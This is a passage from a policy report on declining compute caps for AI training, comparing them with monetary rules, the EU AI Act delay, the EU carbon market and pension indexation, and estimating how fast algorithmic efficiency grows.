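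Some of this looks like time inconsistency. The pledge required little in 2023 and brought early benefits, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Its harder requirements would apply only later. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or something close to one, and he thought such a pause would be a mistake on the merits. He expected the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", an image Volcker also used, to upset people.

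But the Anthropic of 2023 does not seem to have wanted to rule this change out. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version widened the exception to cover a competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky says he always regarded the original as a first version to improve on. He describes the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws, and denies that the main reason for it was a recent discovery that regulation was unlikely. Those flaws are new information of a kind, about how hard it is to write a good commitment.

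The main obstacle was competition. With the same aims and no rivals, Anthropic would have had much less reason to drop the pledge. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that each choose when to release an AI system. The first to release wins the larger share of the market. Both would prefer to wait, but neither can trust the other to do so, and both release too early. Qi cites the dropped pledge as an example. The model assumes that longer development makes a system safer, so it applies more directly to rushed releases than to limits on training. In the model, voluntary promises can hold if they are public and everyone can detect a breach.

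Anthropic's later conduct fits this explanation. Hahn reports in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention* that the company called for a worldwide pause in June 2026, while warning that whoever carried on could take the lead. The call suggests that Anthropic still saw value in a pause that bound everyone. Hahn objects that the company did not specify the conditions for ending the pause, and notes that it had filed for a stock-market listing days before the call.

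The case is therefore weak evidence that a cap authority would be tempted as the theory describes. An authority with power over all developers would not have Anthropic's excuse that it was racing other developers, although states could still race each other. Karnofsky's account of the old policy is more directly useful. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very damaging pause, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not, though he doesn't think the company decided unreasonably. Officials who had to lower a cap whenever a test showed progress could feel similar pressure when interpreting the results.

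The reversal also reduced trust in Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any laboratory's safety promises as worthless. Williams and Freund are less critical. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, so discretion has replaced a rule, however loose.

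### The EU's postponed AI rules

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML had also pressed for a delay of years.

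Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, replied the next day: "There is no grace period. There is no pause." He pointed to the deadlines in the law (Reuters, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*, 2025). In September another official told the European Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table" (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025).

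Before the end of that year, the Commission itself proposed a delay. Regulation 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It did not suspend the whole Act, so the September statement was literally true, but Regnier's broader denial turned out to be wrong.

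The legislators said they postponed the date because technical standards and national authorities were late, and keeping it would have raised costs. The lateness was only partly new information, because the governments that agreed to the delay were also responsible for setting up the authorities. In my interpretation, the lack of preparation may have played the same role as the houses. A company or ministry that expected a postponement had less reason to prepare, and once enough of them were unprepared, postponing became the sensible choice. It is unclear whether anyone delayed preparing for that reason, and the lobbying was intense, so the case fits several explanations.

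A compute cap would need similar groundwork: an agreed way to count FLOP, trained inspectors and monitoring equipment. If any of this were late, the authority would have a defensible reason to delay lowering the cap.

### The EU's falling carbon cap

The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, is the closest working example of a preset decline. It caps the total greenhouse gases from power stations, factories and some flights, and companies trade permits to emit within that total. The cap falls by the same amount every year because the annual cut, known as the linear reduction factor, is a percentage of a fixed baseline. A compute cap meant to offset steady efficiency growth would have to fall each year by the same percentage of the previous year's cap.

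A 2009 law set the percentage at 1.74% from 2013, and a 2018 law raised it to 2.2% from 2021. The later figures come from Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

| Years | Yearly reduction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% | Law of 2009 |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | Law of 2018 |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | Reform of 2023 |
| From 2028 | 4.4% | Reform of 2023 |
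| 2031–2035 | 3.7% | Proposal of July 2026 |
| 2036–2040 | 1.7% | Proposal of July 2026 |

Both completed revisions made the cap fall faster, which time inconsistency would not predict. The EU had adopted more ambitious climate targets, so its aims had changed. According to *The EU might weaken its landmark climate law* (Winters, 2026), the system has helped reduce the EU's industrial carbon emissions by about 50% since 2005. So a schedule can have a large effect even if legislators keep rewriting it.

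The pressure has since turned the other way. In November 2025 EU environment ministers backed a one-year delay, to 2028, for a separate carbon market covering road fuel and heating. On 8 July 2026 Reuters' *EU Plans Slower CO2 Cuts, More Free Permits for Industry* (2026) made public plans to let industry emit for longer, and the Commission made its formal proposal on 17 July. The proposal would lower the percentage, give companies free permits beyond 2030 and halve the rate at which a reserve takes surplus permits off the market. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) reports that companies could also use international carbon credits from 2036.

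In November a leaked compromise was meant to shield industry from rising carbon costs, and environmental groups warned that its concessions could undermine the 2040 climate target (Euronews, *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened*, 2026). The proposal is not yet law. From 2031 to 2040, the existing rate would lower the cap by up to 44% of the baseline, and the proposed rates would lower it by 27% (own calculation, ignoring changes in coverage).

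Industry lobbying is the most visible cause, but probably not the only one. The Commission says it is keeping its target of a 90% cut in net emissions by 2040. New leadership at the Commission cannot explain the change, because Ursula von der Leyen was already its president when it proposed the stricter rates in 2021. The Parliament and several governments have changed since then, though. Von der Leyen also cited "changing global realities", which would count as new information.

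The flood-plain problem may also have contributed (own interpretation). The falling cap was meant to make companies replace dirty plants in advance. Where companies have not done so, expensive permits in the 2030s will do more harm, which makes relief more attractive. If relief is granted, companies that invested early lose part of their reward, and everyone has less reason to believe the next schedule.

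The preset schedule made the reversal slow and public but did not prevent it. The proposed rates would start in 2031, more than four years after the announcement and over twice the notice that Kydland and Prescott suggested for monetary rules. Parliament and the member states must also agree to any change, and the cap keeps falling until they do. A compute cap that falls only when experts act would have the opposite default, so the experts could loosen it simply by not meeting.

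### What commitment would be worth

In the invented example above, the yearly loss rises from $100 billion to $300 billion when investors don't believe the cap will hold, so a credible commitment would be worth $200 billion a year. It would be worth nothing if investors expected the cap to hold anyway. As in Barro and Gordon's model, a strict authority that nobody believes does worst, with a loss of $500 billion in this example.

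The authority could also reduce the temptation directly. It could limit very large training clusters, much as a law can ban building on the flood plain, and enforce the limit through construction permits and a register of chips (own suggestion). The limit would work even if investors doubted the cap, because it would stop them from building the capacity that later makes relaxing the cap attractive. It would have to come early, while most of the committed money is still unspent.

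AI developers who expect a compute cap to fall have more reason to look for ways to get more from each FLOP, and their success would make the cap less effective. Climate policy does not share this problem, because companies that expect a falling carbon cap invest in cleaner methods, which is the cap's purpose. A compute schedule that developers believed might therefore have to fall faster than one they doubted (own argument). The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose would counter this, if they could be enforced.

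Official statements are poor evidence that people believe a schedule. The Commission firmly denied any delay to the AI Act only months before proposing one. Carbon permits are traded, and the prices of contracts for delivery in later years give some indication of what traders expect. A cap on the size of each training run gives developers nothing to trade, so observers would have to look at investment instead (own suggestions). If investors believed the cap would fall, they would design new data centres mainly for running finished models and leave out the costly networking that giant training runs need. Lenders would charge more to finance sites that depend on such runs, and companies would write down equipment they expected the cap to leave idle.

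Share prices would offer another clue. If investors had believed the authority would lower the cap on schedule, news of a postponement should push up the shares of companies that sell training hardware. If the shares barely moved, investors had probably expected the postponement.

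## How far would a preset schedule miss if efficiency gains were misjudged?

Friedman's rule of constant money growth rests on an equation much like E = C × A:

MV = PY

In the equation MV = PY, M is the stock of money, V its velocity, P the price level and Y the quantity of goods and services the economy produces. Both sides equal total spending in a year. The equation holds by definition, because economists calculate V by dividing total spending by M. Policymakers can use it as a guide only if they add a forecast of V. If output grows by 3% a year and velocity falls by 1%, money can grow by 4% a year without raising prices (own example). Friedman thought money growth of 3 to 5% a year would keep prices roughly stable.

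In this report's analogy, a compute cap sets physical compute (C) as Friedman's rule sets the money supply (M), and efficiency (A) corresponds to velocity. Both rules fix one factor and depend on the other growing predictably. A central bank can work out velocity within months because statisticians measure both money and spending. But nobody measures effective compute directly, and researchers still disagree about how fast efficiency grew ten years ago.

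### When velocity changed course

From the early 1950s to about 1980, the velocity of American M1 (cash and money in chequing accounts) rose by roughly 3% a year. The rise was steady enough to make targets for money growth look workable, and in October 1979 the Federal Reserve under Volcker began to base policy on money growth. It let short-term interest rates move as much as this required, at times to close to 20%.

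In 1981 banks across the United States began to pay interest on chequing accounts. Savers left money there that they had no plans to spend, and M1 counted all of it. Inflation and interest rates then fell, so people lost less by holding money. The Fed's target for M1 growth in 1982 was 2.5 to 5.5%. M1 grew by about 8.5% and total spending by a little under 4%, so velocity (total spending divided by M1) fell by about 4%, when the old trend implied a rise of 3%. If the Fed had held M1 growth to 4% and velocity had fallen as much, total spending would have shrunk slightly (own calculation), in a year when unemployment passed 10%. The Fed stopped using M1 to guide policy that October.

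Friedman objected that the Fed had never tried his rule, since money growth swung more widely after 1979 than before. That is true, but steadier growth in M1 would not have kept people from moving their savings into it. He also expected the fast money growth of 1982 and 1983 to bring inflation back, but it did not.

The Bank of Canada set a target for M1 growth in 1975 and lowered it in steps. It mostly kept growth within or below the target, but inflation still exceeded 12% in 1981 because Canadians were moving money out of M1 into new savings accounts. The Bank dropped the target in 1982 because, according to its governor, Gerald Bouey, its measures of money had stopped working.

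Britain came closest to a preset schedule of declines. In March 1980 the government published four years of targets for growth in a broader measure of money, starting at 7 to 11% and falling by one point a year. In the first year the measure grew by nearly a fifth, partly because of the end of a control known as "the corset", which had penalised banks whose deposits grew too fast. Banks had avoided it by arranging loans through channels left out of the statistics, and this business returned to their books when the government lifted the control in June 1980. Britain was in a deep recession, and inflation fell from 18% in 1980 to about 5% in 1983, even though policy was far too loose when judged by the target. The government raised the target ranges in 1982 and gave up on the measure a few years later.

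Canada met its targets for money growth but did not bring inflation down as intended, while Britain missed its targets and inflation fell anyway. In both countries the schedule was a poor guide because the relationship between money growth and inflation had changed.

### How the error grows

A preset schedule for lowering compute caps could miss its target by a factor of two or more if efficiency gains were misjudged. In monetary policy, a much smaller error was enough to end the Federal Reserve's experiment with money-supply targets, when the velocity of money missed its trend by about seven percentage points in 1982.

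Suppose the parties assume that algorithmic efficiency multiplies by s each year, and it actually multiplies by g. After t years the cap has fallen to C₀/sᵗ and efficiency has risen to gᵗ. The largest legal training run then has an effective compute of

E = (C₀/sᵗ) × gᵗ = C₀ × (g/s)ᵗ

The intended level was C₀, so the cap is too loose by a factor of (g/s)ᵗ. If g is smaller than s, the factor is below one and the cap is too tight.

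If a cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and its schedule assumes that efficiency triples each year, when it actually rises tenfold, the schedule allows 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. Efficiency has by then risen a thousandfold, so a run of that size has an effective compute of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 37 times the intended limit. A fixed cap would be a thousand times too loose, so even this badly misjudged schedule offsets part of the efficiency gain.

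If the schedule instead assumes that efficiency improves tenfold a year and the true rate is threefold, the cap after three years is 10^21 FLOP, when 3.7 × 10^22 would have been low enough. The cap is then 37 times lower than necessary, and the best legal model is much less capable than the parties meant to permit. Developers would have every reason to point out this error, but no reason to point out that a cap was too loose.

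Smaller errors also compound. A schedule that assumes efficiency triples each year when it actually quadruples is 2.4 times too loose after three years and 18 times too loose after ten (own calculations). Year-to-year variation matters less than an error in the trend, because fast and slow years partly cancel out.

### How fast does efficiency grow?

The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much training compute each level of skill at predicting text required over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the result as a halving of the compute needed every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That equals 2.7 times a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3 (own calculation). The *International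 AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its figure of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study.

The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. The statistical model wrongly assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at any given date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, acknowledges in a review of the evidence that this could have made the estimate too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

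Part of the disagreement is about how large the efficiency gains have been. To find the inventions behind them, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small Transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, these changes accounted for less than a tenfold difference. The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and it increased with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

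For a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated efficiency gain since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from two changes that matter more in larger training runs: the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold, or 1.3 times a year (own calculation).

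A falling cap pushes developers back toward smaller training runs. If the next big invention also works best at large scale, capped developers will gain less from it than estimates from the largest models suggest, so a schedule based on those estimates will be too tight (own inference).

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer methods a 3.7-fold gain. Together they improved efficiency by only 1.57 times a year. Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtering data helps small models most, which would make efficiency grow faster under a low cap rather than slower.

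*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) is even more sceptical about the methods themselves. Excluding the Transformer, it puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at under tenfold, or about 30% a year. Its author claims no expertise, but offers a useful check from nanochat, a recent hobbyist project that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at about one six-hundredth of the cost. The author guesses that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, better use of the hardware 2.5, better algorithms 5 and better data 8. Only the last two reduce the FLOP that a cap counts. Together they give a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year (own calculation).

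These low figures leave out much of what has made recent models better. Patel and Han did not test text written by other AI models, or the further training that teaches a model to reason at length. Whether a gain comes from better design or better training data, it lets a legal training run produce a more capable model. The low figures are therefore closer to a floor than to a central estimate.

### Estimates from test scores

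Test scores capture more of these gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined results from 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in one family share the same algorithms and data, so one can find k by comparing the small models with the large ones. One can then calculate b for every model and see how fast it rises. Among the most capable models, the central estimate is a factor of 6 per year, with a range from 1 to 50. Among the models with the best algorithms of their time, it is a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

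Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from only twelve of Meta's Llama models, in three families. For the most capable models, the Llama 2 family alone implies a 4-fold efficiency gain per year, while the Llama 3.1 family alone implies a 20-fold gain.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses a more direct method that does not need k. For each of several score levels on an index of ten tests, Scher, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, identified the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median factor of 16 per year and a weighted average factor of 57, rounded up to 60 in the title.

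The median deserves more weight than the average, which depends heavily on one level where the estimated improvement was 30,000 times a year. Without that level, the average falls from 57 to 25 (own calculation). The method also selects the model that seems to have used the least computation, so an underestimate can determine the trend. An early version gave around 200 times a year because of such errors. Readers of the post added that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and that reasoning models shift some computation from training to use. Scher's best guess was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

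One comparison suggests that the method alone does not explain such rates. Alibaba released two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, about seven and a half months apart. The later one performed better with roughly a tenth of the training computation, which would be a 40-fold efficiency gain per year (own calculation). However, a single pair of models cannot establish a trend.

### Which rate matters for a cap?

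A single dataset can produce most of this range. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It separated progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies and models. Shared progress made computation 7.5 times as effective, or about 3.5 times a year.

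They also tracked the size of the smallest training run that reached a fixed, fairly low score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over roughly two years, it shrank 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. That is about 7-fold a year for major developers and 90-fold a year for the wider group (own calculation).

A cap applies to every developer, including the most efficient. If it is meant to keep anyone from building a model above a certain capability, it has to keep up with the best available methods rather than average ones. This favours the higher estimates of efficiency gains.

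Some of that fast progress, however, depends on distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one that has already been trained. A cap would stop developers from training new larger models, but it would not remove the existing ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit that MIRI proposes. Models below a cap of 10^24 FLOP could keep learning from these larger models for years, unless the agreement forbade it (own argument).

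Epoch AI's review found estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, which seems a fair reading of the evidence. If the parties based a schedule on 10, the cap after three years would be 125 times too tight if the true figure were 2, and 125 times too loose if it were 50 (own calculation).

### When the cap reaches hardware that nobody watches

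Even a perfectly accurate schedule eventually lowers the cap to what small, unmonitored clusters can reach. The draft by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, a run that sixteen H100s could complete in about a week and a single H100 in about four months (own calculation). To enforce a cap at that level, inspectors would have to find very small groups of chips.

A cap that starts at 10^24 has to fall a hundredfold to get there. With efficiency growing by a factor of g each year, this takes

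t = log 100 / log g

years. The table applies this formula to the main estimates and adds the error of a schedule that assumes 3 (own calculations).

| Estimate | Yearly factor | A schedule assuming 3, after three years | Years until the cap should reach 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 | 7 times too tight | 10.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3 times too tight | 6.2 |
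| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, rounded | 3 | on target | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 8 times too loose | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 37 times too loose | 2.0 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 8,000 times too loose | 1.1 |

The last column gives the date by which the cap should reach 10^22, regardless of what the schedule requires. Suppose the schedule assumes efficiency triples each year, but it actually grows tenfold. After two years the legal cap is still 1.1 × 10^23, well within the range inspectors can monitor. By then, an unmonitored cluster could take about a week to train a model as capable as those the original cap was meant to exclude, even if inspectors had reported full compliance throughout.

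Negotiation delays use up the same time. If an agreement took two years to negotiate and efficiency grew tenfold a year, a cap meant to be as strict as 10^24 is today would have to start at 10^22. A higher starting point, such as Aguirre's 10^27, would put off the problem for 10.5 years if efficiency tripled each year, or 5 years if it grew tenfold, but it would allow much more capable models from the start (own calculations).

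The parties could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, which would become more expensive and intrusive as the size threshold fell. They could also try to slow efficiency gains. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

### The cap changes the trend

All these estimates describe a world without a cap. *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas, explained why that is a problem. Economists were using estimates of people's past behaviour to predict the effects of new policies. But people's behaviour depends partly on the policy in force, so a new policy can change the relationship on which the prediction relies. This objection, known as the Lucas critique, also explains why the tax credit in Kydland and Prescott's simulations kept surprising the officials who adjusted it.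 Britain's corset similarly distorted the money statistics.

A compute cap could speed up efficiency gains by giving developers more reason to look for them, which *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* describes as plausible. The paper counts 36 innovations used in two leading open models. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter needed hardly any computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

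The count may overstate how much research could continue under a cap, because it leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. It also understates that amount in one respect, because it includes all the computation reported for an innovation in the total compared with the cap, whereas a cap on each model would allow a laboratory to run any number of small experiments.

A cap could also hold back research. The innovations that did need computation used about 2.5 times more of it each year, and if that continued, the typical one would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Gundlach and colleagues argue that an idea that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment, so researchers under a cap might never recognise it. The computation used for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period they studied, and they suspect that much of the measured progress in algorithms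 came from that growth. If they are right, a cap would slow algorithmic progress, which is the reason the cap has to keep falling.

Recent experience suggests the opposite. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

AI systems that do AI research could make the forecast wrong in a different way. Tadepalli models AI taking over more of the research while computing hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed. In 49% of the simulations, progress became self-sustaining and kept accelerating. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, and the model leaves out the computation needed for experiments, which a cap would restrict. But if progress accelerated at all like this, no constant yearly factor would match the efficiency gains, and a schedule could go from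 too tight to far too loose within a few years.

I suspect a cap would speed up efficiency gains at first, while there were still untested ideas that take little compute to test and large existing models to learn from, and slow them later as both ran out. The parties could schedule the cap to fall faster in the early years, but they would have to guess when to slow the decline. A formula tied to measured efficiency would adjust to the change without anyone having to predict it, if the measurement were good enough.

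## Could the cap be tied to a measured index, as pensions are tied to prices?

The United States raises Social Security pensions each year by the rise in a consumer price index, so nobody has to forecast inflation or vote on the increase. A compute cap could similarly fall as measured algorithmic efficiency rises. Errors in the efficiency data would then carry over into the cap, and economists have half a century of experience with formulas that went wrong.

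### Rules that respond to data

Friedman's rule took no account of new information. In 1993 John Taylor proposed one that did, in *Discretion versus Policy Rules in Practice*. It sets the short-term interest rate, i, which the Federal Reserve controls:

i = π + 2 + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here π is inflation over the past year and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. The first 2 is the normal interest rate after inflation, and the second is the inflation target. If inflation is 4% and output is 1% above that sustainable level, the rate should be 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5%. With inflation on target and no output gap, it should be 4%. Each extra percentage point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing costs more even after adjusting for inflation.

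McCallum, who appeared earlier as a critic of the time-inconsistency argument, worked out a rule for money growth in the late 1980s. It corrects Friedman's weak point, the assumption that velocity follows a steady trend. In a common version, the money issued by the central bank should grow by

Δb = Δx* − Δv + 0.5(Δx* − Δx)

where Δx* is the target growth of total spending, Δx is its latest growth, and Δv is the average yearly growth of velocity over the past four years. Suppose the target is 5%, velocity has been rising by 1% a year, and spending grew by only 3%. Money should then grow by 5 − 1 + 1 = 5%. The four-year average keeps the rule from chasing every blip, but it also makes the rule slow. If velocity suddenly fell by 4% in one year, the average would drop by only 1.25 points (own calculation).

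Since efficiency plays the part of velocity, the equivalent for compute is simple (own mapping):

next year's cap = this year's cap / ĝ

where ĝ is the measured growth factor of algorithmic efficiency over the past year. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and efficiency has quadrupled, but the statistical office measures a tripling. The cap falls to 3.3 × 10^23 when it should have fallen to 2.5 × 10^23, so the largest legal run has a third more effective compute than intended. If the office measures the following year correctly, the cap is still a third too loose, because the formula divides a figure that was already wrong. If the office makes the same mistake every year, the formula does no better than a preset schedule with the same error.

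The Federal Reserve had a similar problem in the 1970s, when it based each new money target on the latest actual money stock. Economists called this "base drift". The office can avoid it by dividing the original cap by total efficiency growth since the base year. Whenever the office improves its estimate of that growth, the next cap will also correct for earlier errors.

A delay between measuring efficiency and changing the cap also makes the cap too loose. If efficiency triples each year and the office measures it up to the end of June for a cap that applies from January, the cap is 1.7 times too loose on its first day and 5.2 times too loose by the end of December. Lowering the cap by about 9% every month would remove most of the December error. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, the cap would be 3 times too loose at the start of January and 32 times too loose by the end of December,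 but the error would fall back to 3 times the next January (own calculations).

A rule closer to Taylor's would respond to the outcome (own suggestion). Officials would compare the best legal model's score with the score the cap is meant to allow, and lower the cap in proportion to the gap. If the model scored 6 points too high and a tenfold increase in computation was thought to add 12 points, they would cut the cap by a factor of 10^(6/12), or about 3. If the increase actually added only 8 points, the cut would remove 4 of the 6 points and leave 2 for the next round. The rule therefore tolerates errors about how much computation raises the score. However, it does nothing until somebody has trained a model that is too capable, so it could only supplement the regular reductions.

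### What indexation has taught

In the 1970s many American wage contracts raised pay automatically with prices. Jo Anna Gray, in *Wage Indexation* (1976), and Stanley Fischer, in *Wage Indexation and Macroeconomic Stability* (1977), asked how closely pay should follow prices. If prices rise because the central bank has issued too much money, full indexation works well, because real wages stay the same and employment does not change. But if prices rise because oil has become scarce, the economy produces less and real wages have to fall to keep everyone in work. Full indexation prevents that fall, so firms lay people off. Gray concluded that wages should usually follow prices only partly, and more closely where monetary disturbances are the larger problem.

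An efficiency index could also rise because of a better training method, which calls for a lower cap, or because developers had practised on the test questions, which does not (own analogy). Officials who cannot tell the two apart should respond to only part of an unexpected rise. Suppose they expected efficiency to triple, the index shows a tenfold rise, and experience suggests that half of the difference, on a logarithmic scale, is error. They would then cut the cap by a factor of √(3 × 10), or about 5.5. If the tenfold growth was real and continued, the cap would be 1.8 times too loose after one year and 6 times after three (own calculation). A cap formula would therefore need a fixed date for correcting such drift, just as wage contracts expire and let both sides correct theirs.

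The US Congress made a more basic mistake when it indexed Social Security in 1972. Its formula paid new pensioners a percentage of their past average wage, and raised that percentage in line with prices. But wages also rise with prices, so the formula counted inflation twice. In a simplified example, a worker with an average wage of $500 a month and a rate of 40% gets a pension of $200 a month. If prices and wages double, the rate becomes 80% and the wage $1,000, so the pension is $800, four times the original (own calculation). The formula would have caused little trouble with the modest inflation of earlier decades, but inflation in the 1970s made new pensions rise much faster than wages, which threatened the system's finances.

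Congress corrected the formula in 1977. Since then, the system has adjusted a worker's past pay for average wage growth and applied the price index only to the resulting pension. The correction left people born shortly after the cut-off with lower pensions than slightly older people with similar careers, and they campaigned against it for years. If a compute formula had an error that favoured developers, they would also have something to lose from its correction.

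The index itself can also contain a subtler error. In 1996 a commission appointed by the Senate and chaired by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It attributed more than half of the bias to new products and better quality. Mobile phones, for example, entered the index only in 1998, after their price had fallen steeply. Over twenty years, an error of 1.1 points a year would leave pensions about 24% higher than if they had tracked the cost of living (own calculation). Economists disputed the estimate, and Congress never wrote it into law, but the statisticians changed some of their methods.

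AI tests change faster than the baskets of goods used in price indexes. If a new test joins an index only after models have begun to do well on it, the index misses the early gains. An index that showed growth of 2.7 times a year when the true rate was 3 would leave the cap 2.9 times as high as it should be after ten years (own calculation).

### Figures that change later

In *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001), Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, reconstructed the figures officials had from 1987 to 1992 and applied Taylor's rule to them. The resulting interest rates differed considerably from those that revised data gave later. Much of the difference came from the output gap, because statisticians revise output figures and economists revise their estimates of the sustainable level. If officials misjudge the gap by 4 percentage points, the interest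 rate from Taylor's rule will be off by 2 percentage points (own calculation).

Estimates of AI efficiency depend on figures at least as uncertain. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates had been far higher (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anyone who assumes a run used five times its actual computation will underestimate its efficiency fivefold. Under an enforced cap, inspectors would know the true FLOP, so this error should shrink.

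Changes in the trend would still be hard to spot in time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that in April 2024 the best models' scores began to improve almost twice as fast. Its data run to at least November 2025, a year and a half after the change. A formula can respond to a new trend before anyone recognises it, which is its advantage over a schedule. But officials would lose much of that advantage if they averaged several years of data to reduce noise, as McCallum's rule does.

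### A limit that grows by 58% a year

One early proposal contains a kind of index. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post from 2023, calls for keeping the growth of AI training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. That is 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. The trend at the time was about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The proposal is modelled on the 2°C climate target and deliberately leaves open how to enforce the limit. It sets the starting level at 10^24 FLOP on 1 January 2022. Because that date is in the past, nobody can win a higher starting level by dragging out the negotiations.

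The post suggests measuring each model's "effective training footprint". This includes all computation since the model's weights were random numbers, and adds the footprints of any models that developers combine into one system. If a major innovation cuts the FLOP needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses it goes up by the same factor. The footprint is therefore a measure of effective compute, and a limit that grows by 58% a year can still mean a falling cap on FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, the FLOP cap changes by a factor of

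1.58 / 3 = 0.53

a year. By 2026 the limit on effective compute would have risen to 6.3 × 10^24, but a developer could use only 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP to reach it. With tenfold growth in efficiency, the FLOP cap would fall by 84% a year. At the 1.57-fold growth that Patel and Han measured in small models, it would hardly move (own calculations).

Parties who agree on the index can still disagree about how fast capability should grow. If they want it to grow by a factor of h each year, the cap should be multiplied by h/ĝ each year. The target is close to h = 1 in most of the treaty drafts and h = 1.58 in the 2023 post.

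Officials would have to raise the footprint or lower the cap, but not both. If efficiency tripled and they multiplied each footprint by 3 and also divided the cap by 3, the permitted FLOP would fall to a ninth of its earlier level. Counting the efficiency gain twice would repeat the mistake of the 1972 pension formula (own comparison).

The adjustment for innovations is the weakest part of the proposal. It covers only major innovations, although many small improvements can add up to an equally large gain. It also uses a single factor for each innovation, but the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale.

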